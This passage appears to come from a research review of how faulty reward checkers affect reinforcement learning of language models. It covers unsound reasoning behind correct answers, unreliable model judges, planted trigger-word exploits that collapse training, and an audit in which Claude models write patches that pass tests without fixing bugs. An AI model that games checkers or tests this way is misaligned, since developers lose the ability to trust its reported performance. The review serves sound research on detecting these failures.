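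Guo and colleagues describe these solutions as reward hacking, but their data can't establish that. They didn't examine the same models before reinforcement learning, and the models might already have been bad at proving olympiad results. Wen and colleagues followed a model through training and saw precision rise, though they relied on a language model as judge and used mostly easier problems. Both findings could be true, since training on answers might improve reasoning and still leave half the right answers on olympiad problems without a valid argument.

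### Who judges the reasoning

Reading solutions is slow, so most researchers would like a language model to do it. Guo and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 as judges of the same solutions. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that were flawed with the share of flawed solutions that were flagged.

On the OpenMathReasoning problems, the judges' scores ranged from 20% for OpenAI's o1 to 70% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of those 56 solutions, 26 were flawed, so a judge that called every solution flawed would have scored 63%, higher than five of the seven judges. High scores on the IMO problems, up to 97.5%, mean little because none of the IMO answers came with sound reasoning, so nearly any strict judge would score well.

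Judging each step in a separate query raised QwQ-32B's score on the OpenMathReasoning problems from 38% to 59%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 63% to 76%. Newer models may well be better judges, but a case in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) suggests one way that even a strong model can fail. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a solution with its steps shuffled. The model worked out every value itself, confirmed the final answer of 19 hours and found no real logical flaw, calling the order merely "not ideal". A judge that can solve the problem may end up grading its own solution instead of the one it was given. One case can't show how often this happens, and the behaviour is hard to classify. In 100 examples, people and a language model agreed only 73 times on whether a judge had solved the problem independently or followed the given steps.

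A judge's instructions also affect the rate it reports. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tells its judge to mark a solution as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported, and lists skipped steps along with random guesses and errors of logic or arithmetic. Under that rule, a solution that omits an obvious line of algebra could count as flawed, though a teacher who asked only whether the argument could be completed would accept it. Two audits can therefore report different values of p for the same solutions without either being wrong.

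Some methods try to do without a judge. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) combines many solutions to one problem and keeps only the steps that most of them share. In *Reasoning on the Manifold*, Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026) work with diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words. They mask part of a finished solution, let the model fill it in again and treat a close match to the original as a sign that the solution is valid.

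Both methods depend on bad reasoning being unusual or unstable for the model. That is a reasonable assumption for careless slips, but much less safe for a wrong route that training has reinforced, because the policy will produce that route often and may restore it easily. For example, if a policy had learned to look at gold medals in nine attempts out of ten, the correct step would be the unusual one.

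### Guessing and the weights in GRPO

Wang and colleagues approach the problem from the answers instead of the reasoning. Some right answers are easy to guess, and they argue that GRPO gives lucky guesses too much weight. In a group with n⁺ rewarded attempts and n⁻ unrewarded ones, GRPO's formula gives each rewarded attempt an advantage of

√(n⁻/n⁺)

This produces the earlier figure of 3.87 for a single success among 16 attempts. If eight of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of only 1. Blind guessing on a four-option question gives four right answers in 16 on average. A group with one right answer has done worse than that, yet its one success gets almost four times the weight of each success in the group with eight.

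The large weight applies to the single attempt, not to the question. The advantages of all the rewarded attempts in a group sum to √(n⁺n⁻), which is 3.87 for one success and 8 for eight. Questions with rare successes therefore have less total influence than evenly split ones, but more than they would if every success counted equally.

Wang and colleagues counted five forms of guessable answer in the MATH training set, including small whole numbers. They called a form guessable if a random answer of that form would be right at least 0.5% of the time.

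| Form of answer | Share of problems | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.76% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.00% |
| One of a short list of options | 0.6% | 20% |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 0.99% |

Together these forms cover 55.95% of the problems, but that total depends on the 0.5% cut-off. The second row has a chance of 1 in 201, or 0.498%, which meets the cut-off only after rounding. Without that row, the total would be 33%. Leaving out the numbers already counted in the first row would raise the second row's chance to 1 in 180, which does meet the cut-off. A more useful figure is the average chance of a lucky guess over the whole set, which, based on the table, is about 1.5% even for a guesser who knows which form the answer takes.

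Guessing popular answers works slightly better. A policy that always answered "2" would be right on 2.69% of the problems. Wang and colleagues report 20.6% for picking at random from the ten most common answers, but that must be the share of problems whose answer is among the ten, because picking at random can't beat always giving the most common answer. Random picking would be right about 2.1% of the time.

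That still matters in training, because GRPO works with groups. If a policy picked randomly from those ten answers 16 times per problem, about 17% of its groups would contain at least one reward. All of those rewards would be spurious, and each would carry a large advantage.

Guessable forms make up 69.2% of the answers at the lowest difficulty level and 45.9% at the highest. Wang and colleagues conclude that guessing does the most damage early in training, when a policy solves mainly easy problems. But the damage depends on p as well as f. On a problem with f = 4.76%, fewer than 5% of the policy's rewards are spurious if it solves the problem properly half the time, but 70% are if it does so only 2% of the time. Hard problems with guessable answers are therefore the greater concern, even if there are fewer of them.

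### The SignBalance trial

Wang and colleagues propose replacing GRPO's advantages with ones they call SignBalance. Every rewarded attempt gets 1 and every unrewarded attempt gets −n⁺/n⁻, where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of rewarded and unrewarded attempts in the group, so that the group's advantages still add up to zero. Wang and colleagues argue that this removes the extra weight on guesses.

SignBalance's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by √(n⁺/n⁻). The multiplier is the same for every attempt in a group, so a correct guess and a sound solution to the same question still get equal advantages. SignBalance does change how much each question counts. A question with one success in 16 attempts counts about a quarter as much as under GRPO, and a question with 15 successes counts almost four times as much. This could reduce the influence of guesses if they are concentrated on questions with few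 successes, but it would equally reduce the influence of rare sound solutions, which GRPO's weights help a policy learn from.

In the main trial, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on the MATH problems with groups of 16 attempts. They tested it on eight benchmarks and classed four as having few possible answers. Wen and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Method | Four small-answer-set benchmarks | Four open-answer benchmarks | All eight |
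|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5 | 28.6 | 33.02 |
| GRPO | 38.5 | 30.0 | 34.24 |
| DAPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 36.27 |
| SignBalance | 43.1 | 30.1 | 36.61 |

SignBalance's advantage over GRPO is almost entirely on benchmarks where guessing is easier, as the theory predicts. It scored 71.88 versus 65.62 on SAT-Math and 35.43 versus 29.53 on AQuA. On MATH-500, where guessing hardly helps, it scored three points lower than GRPO.

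That result is hard to interpret because DAPO achieved nearly the same gain by changing how GRPO limits updates and samples questions, not how it weights successes. So a method can do well on these benchmarks without the correction that is supposed to explain SignBalance's success. SignBalance's higher average also depends on one benchmark, AMC, and without it DAPO would have the higher average. The AMC scores fit a set of 83 questions, and if that is the correct number, SignBalance answered only three more than DAPO did. AMC probably doesn't belong among the guessable benchmarks, because no method scored above 11% on it, and blind guessing among five options would score 20%.

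Several of the other differences are small in absolute terms. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the six-point gain over GRPO probably amounts to four questions. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same eight benchmarks. SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO for most of training on three of the guessable benchmarks, so its lead on those three is not just a result of which checkpoint was chosen, but it could still be due to chance variation between runs.

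Trials of the intermediate versions don't isolate the effect of guessing either. Giving every success 1 and every failure −1 removes all dependence on the number of successes, and it raised the average from 34.24 to 35.09. The remaining 1.5 points came from restoring the balance between successes and failures, which makes the penalty for failure depend on the number of successes again. Another version standardizes the rewards of successes and failures separately. Under the formula in the paper, this makes every advantage zero, because all successes have the same reward and so do all failures. Yet this version scored 34.39, slightly above GRPO. Either the formula omits something, or a run with no reward signal did as well as GRPO.

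On a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, SignBalance beat GRPO on every benchmark in a different set of eight, averaging 43.78 against 42.80. Some of the gains came on benchmarks such as GSM8K and OlympiadBench, which the paper classes as open-answer. Guessing can't easily explain those gains, so the new weights may help for some other reason.

### Search agents

The argument about guesses also applies to search agents, which can stumble on the right answer after several useless searches and still earn the full reward. Wang and colleagues count such successes as spurious. This standard is strict because an extra search wastes effort but doesn't make the answer less well supported. If a designer cares only that the agent found a source for its answer, many of these successes are not spurious.

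Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with SignBalance to answer questions using up to four searches each, averaged 37.80 on six question sets. StepSearch was next best at 36.44, and Search-R1, the agent whose set-up the experiment followed, averaged 36.00. Two of the sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, accounted for 94% of the total gain over Search-R1. Their questions require several linked facts. The gains on the other four sets were between 0.05 and 0.4 points.

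Longer searches give more room for accidental success, so this pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit any improvement that mainly helps with multi-step questions. The paper presents the advantage formula as the only difference between the agents, yet it also notes that StepSearch rewards individual steps.

### Did anyone see the guesses?

Wang and colleagues estimate that, before training, guesses made up 53.4% of the model's right answers on AQuA (which has five options), 30.1% on MMLU's mathematics questions and 22.8% on SAT-Math. These estimates are the closest the study comes to a count of guesses, since nobody labelled individual attempts. They come from the Rogan–Gladen correction and, like the earlier four-option example, depend on the assumption that the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't find the answer by reasoning.

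Wang and colleagues also argue that guessing explains why GRPO improved the model more on some benchmarks than on others. Averaged over the last 30 checkpoints, the model gained 7.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on GSM8K, but between −0.2 and 5.3 on three multiple-choice sets. They left out two open-answer benchmarks, saying the model was too weak to improve on them, and GRPO's scores on both were lower than before training. With all eight benchmarks included, the best GRPO checkpoint gained 1.4 points on the open-answer sets and 1.1 on the others, so the difference nearly disappears.

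Wang and colleagues also compare two pairs of written solutions. In one pair, the task is to find the largest factor of 54,321 smaller than the number itself. The model trained with GRPO correctly finds 18,107 but then picks the letter for 121. They suggest that the model had learned to choose letters without following its own reasoning. If so, it is unlikely to have learned this from the training set, where only 46 problems had answers from a short list of options. The example is also the reverse of a spurious success, because the reasoning leads to the right answer but the final choice is wrong.

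The reasoning isn't entirely sound either. The GRPO solution states that 18,107 is prime and not divisible by 19, but 18,107 is 19 × 953. The error doesn't affect the result, because dividing 54,321 by its smallest prime factor, 3, gives the largest factor whether or not the quotient is prime. The SignBalance solution chooses the right letter but falsely states that the largest factor of a number is its smallest positive factor. The paper calls the GRPO derivation correct. The graduate students who graded olympiad solutions for Guo and colleagues required every step to follow, so they would probably have marked both solutions as flawed.

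Studies of answer forms and benchmark scores can show that a spurious route exists, and an experiment such as the maze can show that imitating it is harmful. Neither can measure the rate of spurious success in ordinary training, because many combinations of p and f fit the same scores.

A direct test of SignBalance would need fairly little labeling. Researchers could take 100 rewarded attempts from each of the two training runs, on the same questions, and have people label the reasoning without knowing which run it came from. That would be enough to detect a difference in precision of about 14 percentage points. Detecting a difference of five points would take roughly 800 labels from each run.

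## Experiments that plant errors in the checker

Test scores alone rarely separate p from f, but an experimenter who controls the checker can measure both. The experimenter picks a task where a program can check every answer correctly, changes some of the program's results by a known rule, trains a policy on the altered rewards, and scores the policy with the original program. Comparing the original and altered results gives p, t and f at any stage of training. In this section, any attempt that reaches a correct answer counts as a true path, however it got there.

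### Rewards flipped at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. They picked questions at random and flipped the rewards for all four attempts at each. When they flipped 40% of questions, correct answers earned reward with probability t = 0.6 and wrong answers with probability f = 0.4, so J = 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. When they flipped 50%, which makes J zero, training failed.

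Most of that 67-point gain did not require a working checker. Lv and colleagues also tried giving the model a small reward for each stock phrase in its reasoning, such as "we know that", whatever its answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the reasoning grew so long that the model ran out of space to answer. With accurate rewards, the peak was about 5.6 points higher, and flipping 40% of those rewards lowered it by 3.8 points.

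Tolerance also depended on the model. Qwen-2.5-3B still learned at 40% flips, but more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B, the model mentioned earlier, collapsed at 30% flips. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning before training.

They flipped whole questions because they expected that flipping single attempts would slow learning but hardly change the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found that flipping single attempts did more damage. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with a reward equal to the fraction of three tests that a program passed. The table gives the final average reward on 90 other problems, as a percentage of the maximum, with a 10% chance of each flip.

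| What the checker flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Every result in a group of attempts | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test, for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Every result of a single attempt | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Single test results | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, and a single problem is worth 1.1 points, so only the larger differences are informative. But the way GRPO computes advantages gives a reason to expect the pattern. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct and rewards are 0 or 1. With a perfect checker, the correct attempt gets an advantage of 2.65. Flipping the whole group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage, so a 10% chance of a flip lowers the correct attempt's average advantage to 0.9 × 2.65 − 0.1 × 2.65 = 2.12, or 80% of the original. If the checker instead flips each reward independently with the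 same probability, the average is about 1.86, or 70%, because rewarding wrong attempts shrinks the correct one's advantage.

The two ways of flipping rewards differ even more in groups with no correct attempt. Flipping the whole group gives every attempt the same reward, so the model still learns nothing from it. Flipping each reward independently rewards at least one wrong attempt in 57% of such groups. Over many groups, these rewards favor no particular wrong answer, but they make each update noisier.

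With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, averaged over two late evaluations. It did much worse at 40% and above. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports, as Plesner and colleagues largely acknowledge. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference from the clean result runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The result also depends on the measure. At 40%, the peak share of programs that passed all their tests was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for the clean runs, but the noisy and clean runs were equal with 16 attempts per problem.

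### Wrong answers in the key

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) corrupted the answer key for mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered incorrectly, replacing each correct answer with the model's wrong one. On these problems, the checker always rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, which the policy already tends to give.

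After three passes through the problems, the model trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another set of competition problems. A model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box did at least as well as the one trained on wrong labels. The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, with no threshold below which wrong labels were harmless.

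The run on wrong labels earned 149% more reward on average than the clean run, so judging by reward alone would have favored the worse policy. When given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels also scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training.

Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop because the reward reinforces mistakes that the model already favours. On a single question, the policy can exploit the error by repeating its old answer. But the wrong answers to different questions share no feature that always earns reward, so learning to exploit one question helps little with the next. That may be why accuracy declined gradually with the number of wrong labels instead of collapsing.

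The policy did collapse when Zhu and Kang replaced the answers in the key with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. With this key, correct and incorrect responses both earn almost no reward, so J is close to zero, where the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts aimless drift.

### Why the headlines disagree

One of these papers calls an imperfect checker good enough and another calls noisy data destructive, but the accuracy losses they report overlap. With half the labels wrong, every training method Zhu and Kang tried finished more than three points below the clean run on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points when they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. They call that robustness because they compare the loss with a gain of 67 points from a very low start. Zhu and Kang compare training on noisy data with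 training on clean data, and their format-only run suggests this is the fairer comparison.

The same percentage of noise also means different things in the two designs. With 50% flips, J is zero. With 50% wrong labels, half the questions still have correct labels. If 30% of wrong attempts on the other half match the wrong label, and p is the same on both halves, then t is 0.5, f is 0.15 and J is 0.35. By this measure, 50% wrong labels should do less harm than 40% flips, where J is 0.2. But the losses were similar, although the comparison is rough because the models and training methods differ.

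Random flips partly cancel over time, while a wrong label pushes in the same direction on every pass through the data. The experiments of Lv, Plesner and their colleagues are evidence about random flips, but developers who rely on a fixed answer key or test suite mostly face errors that repeat.

### Errors that one habit can trigger

A checker fails worst when a simple habit earns reward on every question. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a task of adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, using four attempts at each of 64 questions per step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. No question came up twice, so a policy couldn't earn reward by memorizing answers.

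The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 fresh questions after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
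| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind the clean run but eventually gets close to it. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then settles well below the clean run. In a *collapse*, accuracy eventually falls, sometimes to almost zero. The patterns held across three random seeds and two other training methods, apart from a slight late decline in one of the plateaus. A shorter experiment on OLMo3-32B showed the same patterns.

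Random errors and wrongly rejected answers mostly delayed learning. OLMo's 13.5-point loss when the checker rejected half its correct answers may not have been just a delay, since 500 steps were too few to show whether the gap would have closed. But some severe errors had only temporary effects. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so t was close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

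Wrongly accepted answers caused the lasting damage. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its output with it and calculated much as before. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the result. For the sum above, one such output gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

### Plateau and collapse in terms of p and f

A plateau and a collapse can look the same in the rewards. To simplify the two Qwen runs, suppose that f goes from 0 to 1 in both and the checker accepts every correct answer. Measured success then rises from 20.6% to 100% in both runs, but p ends at 64.3% in the "Certainly" run and 0.6% in the "python" run.

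The first version of the split given earlier attributes the whole rise to f in both runs, because it multiplies the change in p by t − f₂, which is zero. The other version, which uses the starting value of f, separates them:

| Run | Effect of p | Effect of f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | +43.7 | +35.7 | +79.4 |
| "python" | −20.0 | +99.4 | +79.4 |

In this case the second version is more informative because it shows that one policy improved and the other forgot the task. The spurious-success term also distinguishes them, ending at 36% of all attempts with "Certainly" and 99% with "python".

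The same arithmetic explains why p levels off where it does. Once f reaches 1, every attempt earns reward, so all advantages are zero and training no longer pushes p up. With the 10% tolerance, this meant that about 450 of the 500 steps provided very little training signal.

Even before the plateau, much of the "Certainly" run's gain could have come from the policy becoming more consistent rather than from learning. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, raises the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. The "Certainly" run ended only 11 points above that.

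### Which words do damage

Egashira and colleagues looked for something measurable before training that would predict whether a rewarded phrase leads to a plateau or a collapse. They call their main candidate *conditional advantage*. For a phrase w,

C(w) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain w

where A* is the advantage that an output would have under a perfect checker. C is positive if outputs with the phrase are correct more often than the policy's other outputs. For example, on questions that the policy answers correctly 20% of the time, a C of 0.27 means that about 31% of the outputs with the phrase are correct, and a C of −0.13 means that about 15% are.

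They tested roughly 60 three-word phrases on OLMo, with one run for each. Four of them show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct work led to plateaus. "To the result" occurs naturally in a sum ("add 776.7711 to the result"), so a policy that uses it more often is still doing arithmetic. Phrases associated with errors caused collapse if they were common and had little effect if they were rare. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common. It became rarer during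 training, and the policy did about as well as one trained with a clean checker.

The rare phrase faded, which fits the softmax model, in which common rewarded outputs gain on rare ones. But correct answers were initially more common than "reason step by", so they would have won if only frequency mattered. "Reason step by" probably won because repeating a prompt is easier to learn than decimal arithmetic and works on every question.

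Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and the checker that ruined the other two models did not harm it, a difference that an audit of the checker alone could not have revealed.

The two predictors were tested only on phrases that initially appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, so the results don't show how well they work for much rarer ones. The pattern was less consistent for single words than for three-word phrases. To calculate C, a developer without a perfect checker would need to know which phrases their checker rewards and then label a sample of outputs by hand.

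### A stricter checker that does more harm

In the tolerance experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the true value. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of that range, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers, so f was lower at the start and J was higher, but both models did worse, especially OLMo.

Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. This is plausible. If the true answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small mistakes is accepted most often when its answers center on 100. If a stricter checker accepts only 100 to 110, about half of those answers are rejected, and the policy is accepted much more often when its answers center on 105, which is an overestimate.

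Someone choosing between the two checkers by their initial error rates would therefore have chosen the wrong one. The "python" result also suggests that initial error rate is a poor guide to harm, since an error that is very rare at the start can lead to total collapse, while accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered performance by only three to six points.

### Unreliable triggers and occasional correct checks

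In the experiments described so far, the planted words earned reward every time. When "python" earned reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100 and settled below the level it reached with a clean checker. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training was only slightly slower than with a clean checker.

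This is close to what the theory of gradient training predicts, since a wrong output can stay in the policy indefinitely only if it passes at least as often as correct ones do. At 80%, any correct answers that remain after the habit first spreads still earn more reward than it does and can become common again.

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether a perfect checker could help if a developer could use it only occasionally. Using it on one step in ten was enough to make the plateaus more like delays, but it only slightly slowed the "python" collapse. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect checker on every second step.

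In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to give the correct answer with it, and f on the corrupted steps still rose to 1. The corrupted checker then rewarded every output, which gave the policy no signal to learn from, so nearly all the learning came from the steps with the perfect checker. A developer who monitored only f would have thought the remedy had failed, although p was rising.

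### The dispute over random rewards

The earlier example of random rewards improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025). Random rewards carry no information about the answer, so something other than the checker must have made the model more accurate.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 10% can rise to 12% or fall to 8%. A token with a probability of 90% can fall only to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never restricts its rises. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so limiting only the falls gives the common token a net gain. The policy therefore drifts towards what it already tends to write. For this model, that was reasoning in the style of computer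 code, which on their account helped it solve the problems.

A second explanation is contamination, where the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning began. As evidence, Gupta and Joshi cite *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

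Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping account in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, Chen and colleagues calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and they find gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the model's strength instead.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Clipping is meant to explain what moves the policy when the reward carries no information, while contamination and model strength are meant to explain why that movement raises the score. A model that has memorized many answers could benefit from almost any change that makes its output more consistent, whatever causes that change. Lv and colleagues' results with a phrase-counting reward also suggest that much of the gain on MATH-500 comes from drawing out abilities the model already has.

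Zhu and Kang refute Shao and colleagues' claim about training on wrong labels, but not their claim about random rewards. Shao and colleagues had trained the model on supposedly wrong labels and come within five points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those labels were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or because the checker missed an equivalent form. When the correct labels were removed, the gap to clean training was nine points. Zhu and Kang's experiment with random whole numbers as labels does not test random rewards, because almost no attempts match a fixed random label, whereas a random reward can go to any attempt.

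Gupta and Joshi leave the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Until someone varies these factors one at a time on problems written after the model's training, a gain over the starting model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the checker. A run with a format-only or random reward would be a better baseline.

### Errors of the experimenter's choosing

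Planted errors allow clean experiments because the experimenter knows exactly what the errors are, but they can't show how often real checkers contain such errors. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that the policy already wrote fairly often and rewarded them on every question. Their experiments show what happens once a policy can reach a reliable trigger for reward, but not how likely a policy is to find one in a real test suite.

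Real checkers can also have several faults at once, and their effects don't just add up. Egashira and colleagues combined a checker that accepts "Certainly" with one that rejects English, and the rejection took priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, where it had little reason to write "Certainly", and only learned more slowly. OLMo collapsed completely, although it had merely plateaued when accepting "Certainly" was the checker's sole fault.

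Plesner and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by replacing the test runner with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. They didn't choose the model's errors, and they could still score the policy with the real tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the reward on the real tests peaked at 87.1% of the maximum, close to the 90.0% of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4%. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in how often they erred and which programs they misjudged, so the experiment can't show which of those differences lowered the reward.

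## Audits of real checkers and training on a faulty test suite

Measuring how often real checkers make mistakes, and in which direction, requires an audit that compares their verdicts with a more reliable standard. In this section, any attempt with a correct result counts as a true path, however the policy reached it.

### Answer keys and judging models

Rule-based answer checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on the mathematics answers of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the share of correct answers accepted fell as low as 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems.

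A precision of 99% doesn't guarantee a small f. With t = 0.78, that precision implies an f of about 0.8% for a policy that answers half the questions correctly, but about 7% for one that answers 90% correctly.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit from *TinyV* (2025), in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The checker rejected most of these because it couldn't handle differences in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, whereas 1 − t is a share of correct answers, so t also depends on how often the checker rejects. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, t is about 0.72 when it rejects half of all attempts and about 0.91 when it rejects a fifth.

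A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of checker. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers. The auditor wrote the rewritten versions, so the figures show how much strictness varies but don't measure how often each configuration would reject a policy's own answers.

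Judging models more often err by accepting. The table gives error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected, converted to the notation used here.

| Checker | Material | f | t | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | MATH-500 | 0% | 89.6% | 0.90 |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 83.8% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria | Medical questions | 10.3% | 93.2% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria | Science questions | 19.8% | 95.6% | 0.76 |
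| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 60.8% | 0.59 |

For a policy that answers 10% of questions correctly, the two MATH-500 rows imply a precision of 100% for the rules and 22% for the language model. AceMath-7B-RM's low f comes from artificial mistakes rather than a policy's own, so it may not be a true exception. The medical and science rows used a panel of stronger models as the reference, and those models can also be wrong.

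Researchers who look for responses that mislead a judge get much higher rates. Gupta and Joshi cite averages of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both models from 2024. These rates show what a policy could exploit if it found such responses, not how often its ordinary mistakes would earn reward.

Ordinary mistakes can be hard to catch too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) had two much newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, write Python programs for MBPP and then judge, without running them, the programs that passed MBPP's tests. Zhang counted a program as wrong if it failed the extra tests in MBPP+. When judges accepted every program they rated at least 50% likely to be correct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 70.5% of its own wrong programs and 85.7% of its correct ones. MiMo-v2.5-Pro accepted 90.3% of its wrong programs and 96.7% of its correct ones. J was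 therefore only 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.06 for MiMo-v2.5-Pro.

These programs had already passed one check, so they had no obvious mistakes, and faults in MBPP+ make some correct programs count as wrong. Zhang treats these figures as descriptive, not as a test of any prediction. Still, a developer who used a judge as a second check after a weak test suite would care about this kind of program.

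### Attacking a test suite on purpose

Unit tests can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. In 2023, the EvalPlus project, which produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+, gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. More recent audits cover larger tasks, in which a model must repair a bug in an existing software project. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

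Rajan studied the opposite error on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, Rajan gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the bug report, the tests and part of the reference fix. The model tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on further inputs to compare their behavior. A task counted as *hackable* if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. One such patch made a function that should convert binary data return the word "memoryview" whatever the data contained.

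| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable, judged only on inputs from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what counts as wrong. A patch that differs from the reference fix only on unusual inputs may be a valid alternative, so the last column is the safer measure.

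An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, close to the figure that Gupta and Joshi quote. Rajan lowered the audit's figure after finding that three of the 14 supposedly hackable tasks had accepted only the reference fix or a trivially different version. Fixing a small bug is often the shortest way to pass the tests. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference fix, it still reproduced that fix in 28 of its 91 passing patches, although its task was to avoid solving the problem.

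Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, and found that two to four of 16 tasks were hackable. The sample is small, and Rajan couldn't test the doubtful patches because the run stored only excerpts of patches.

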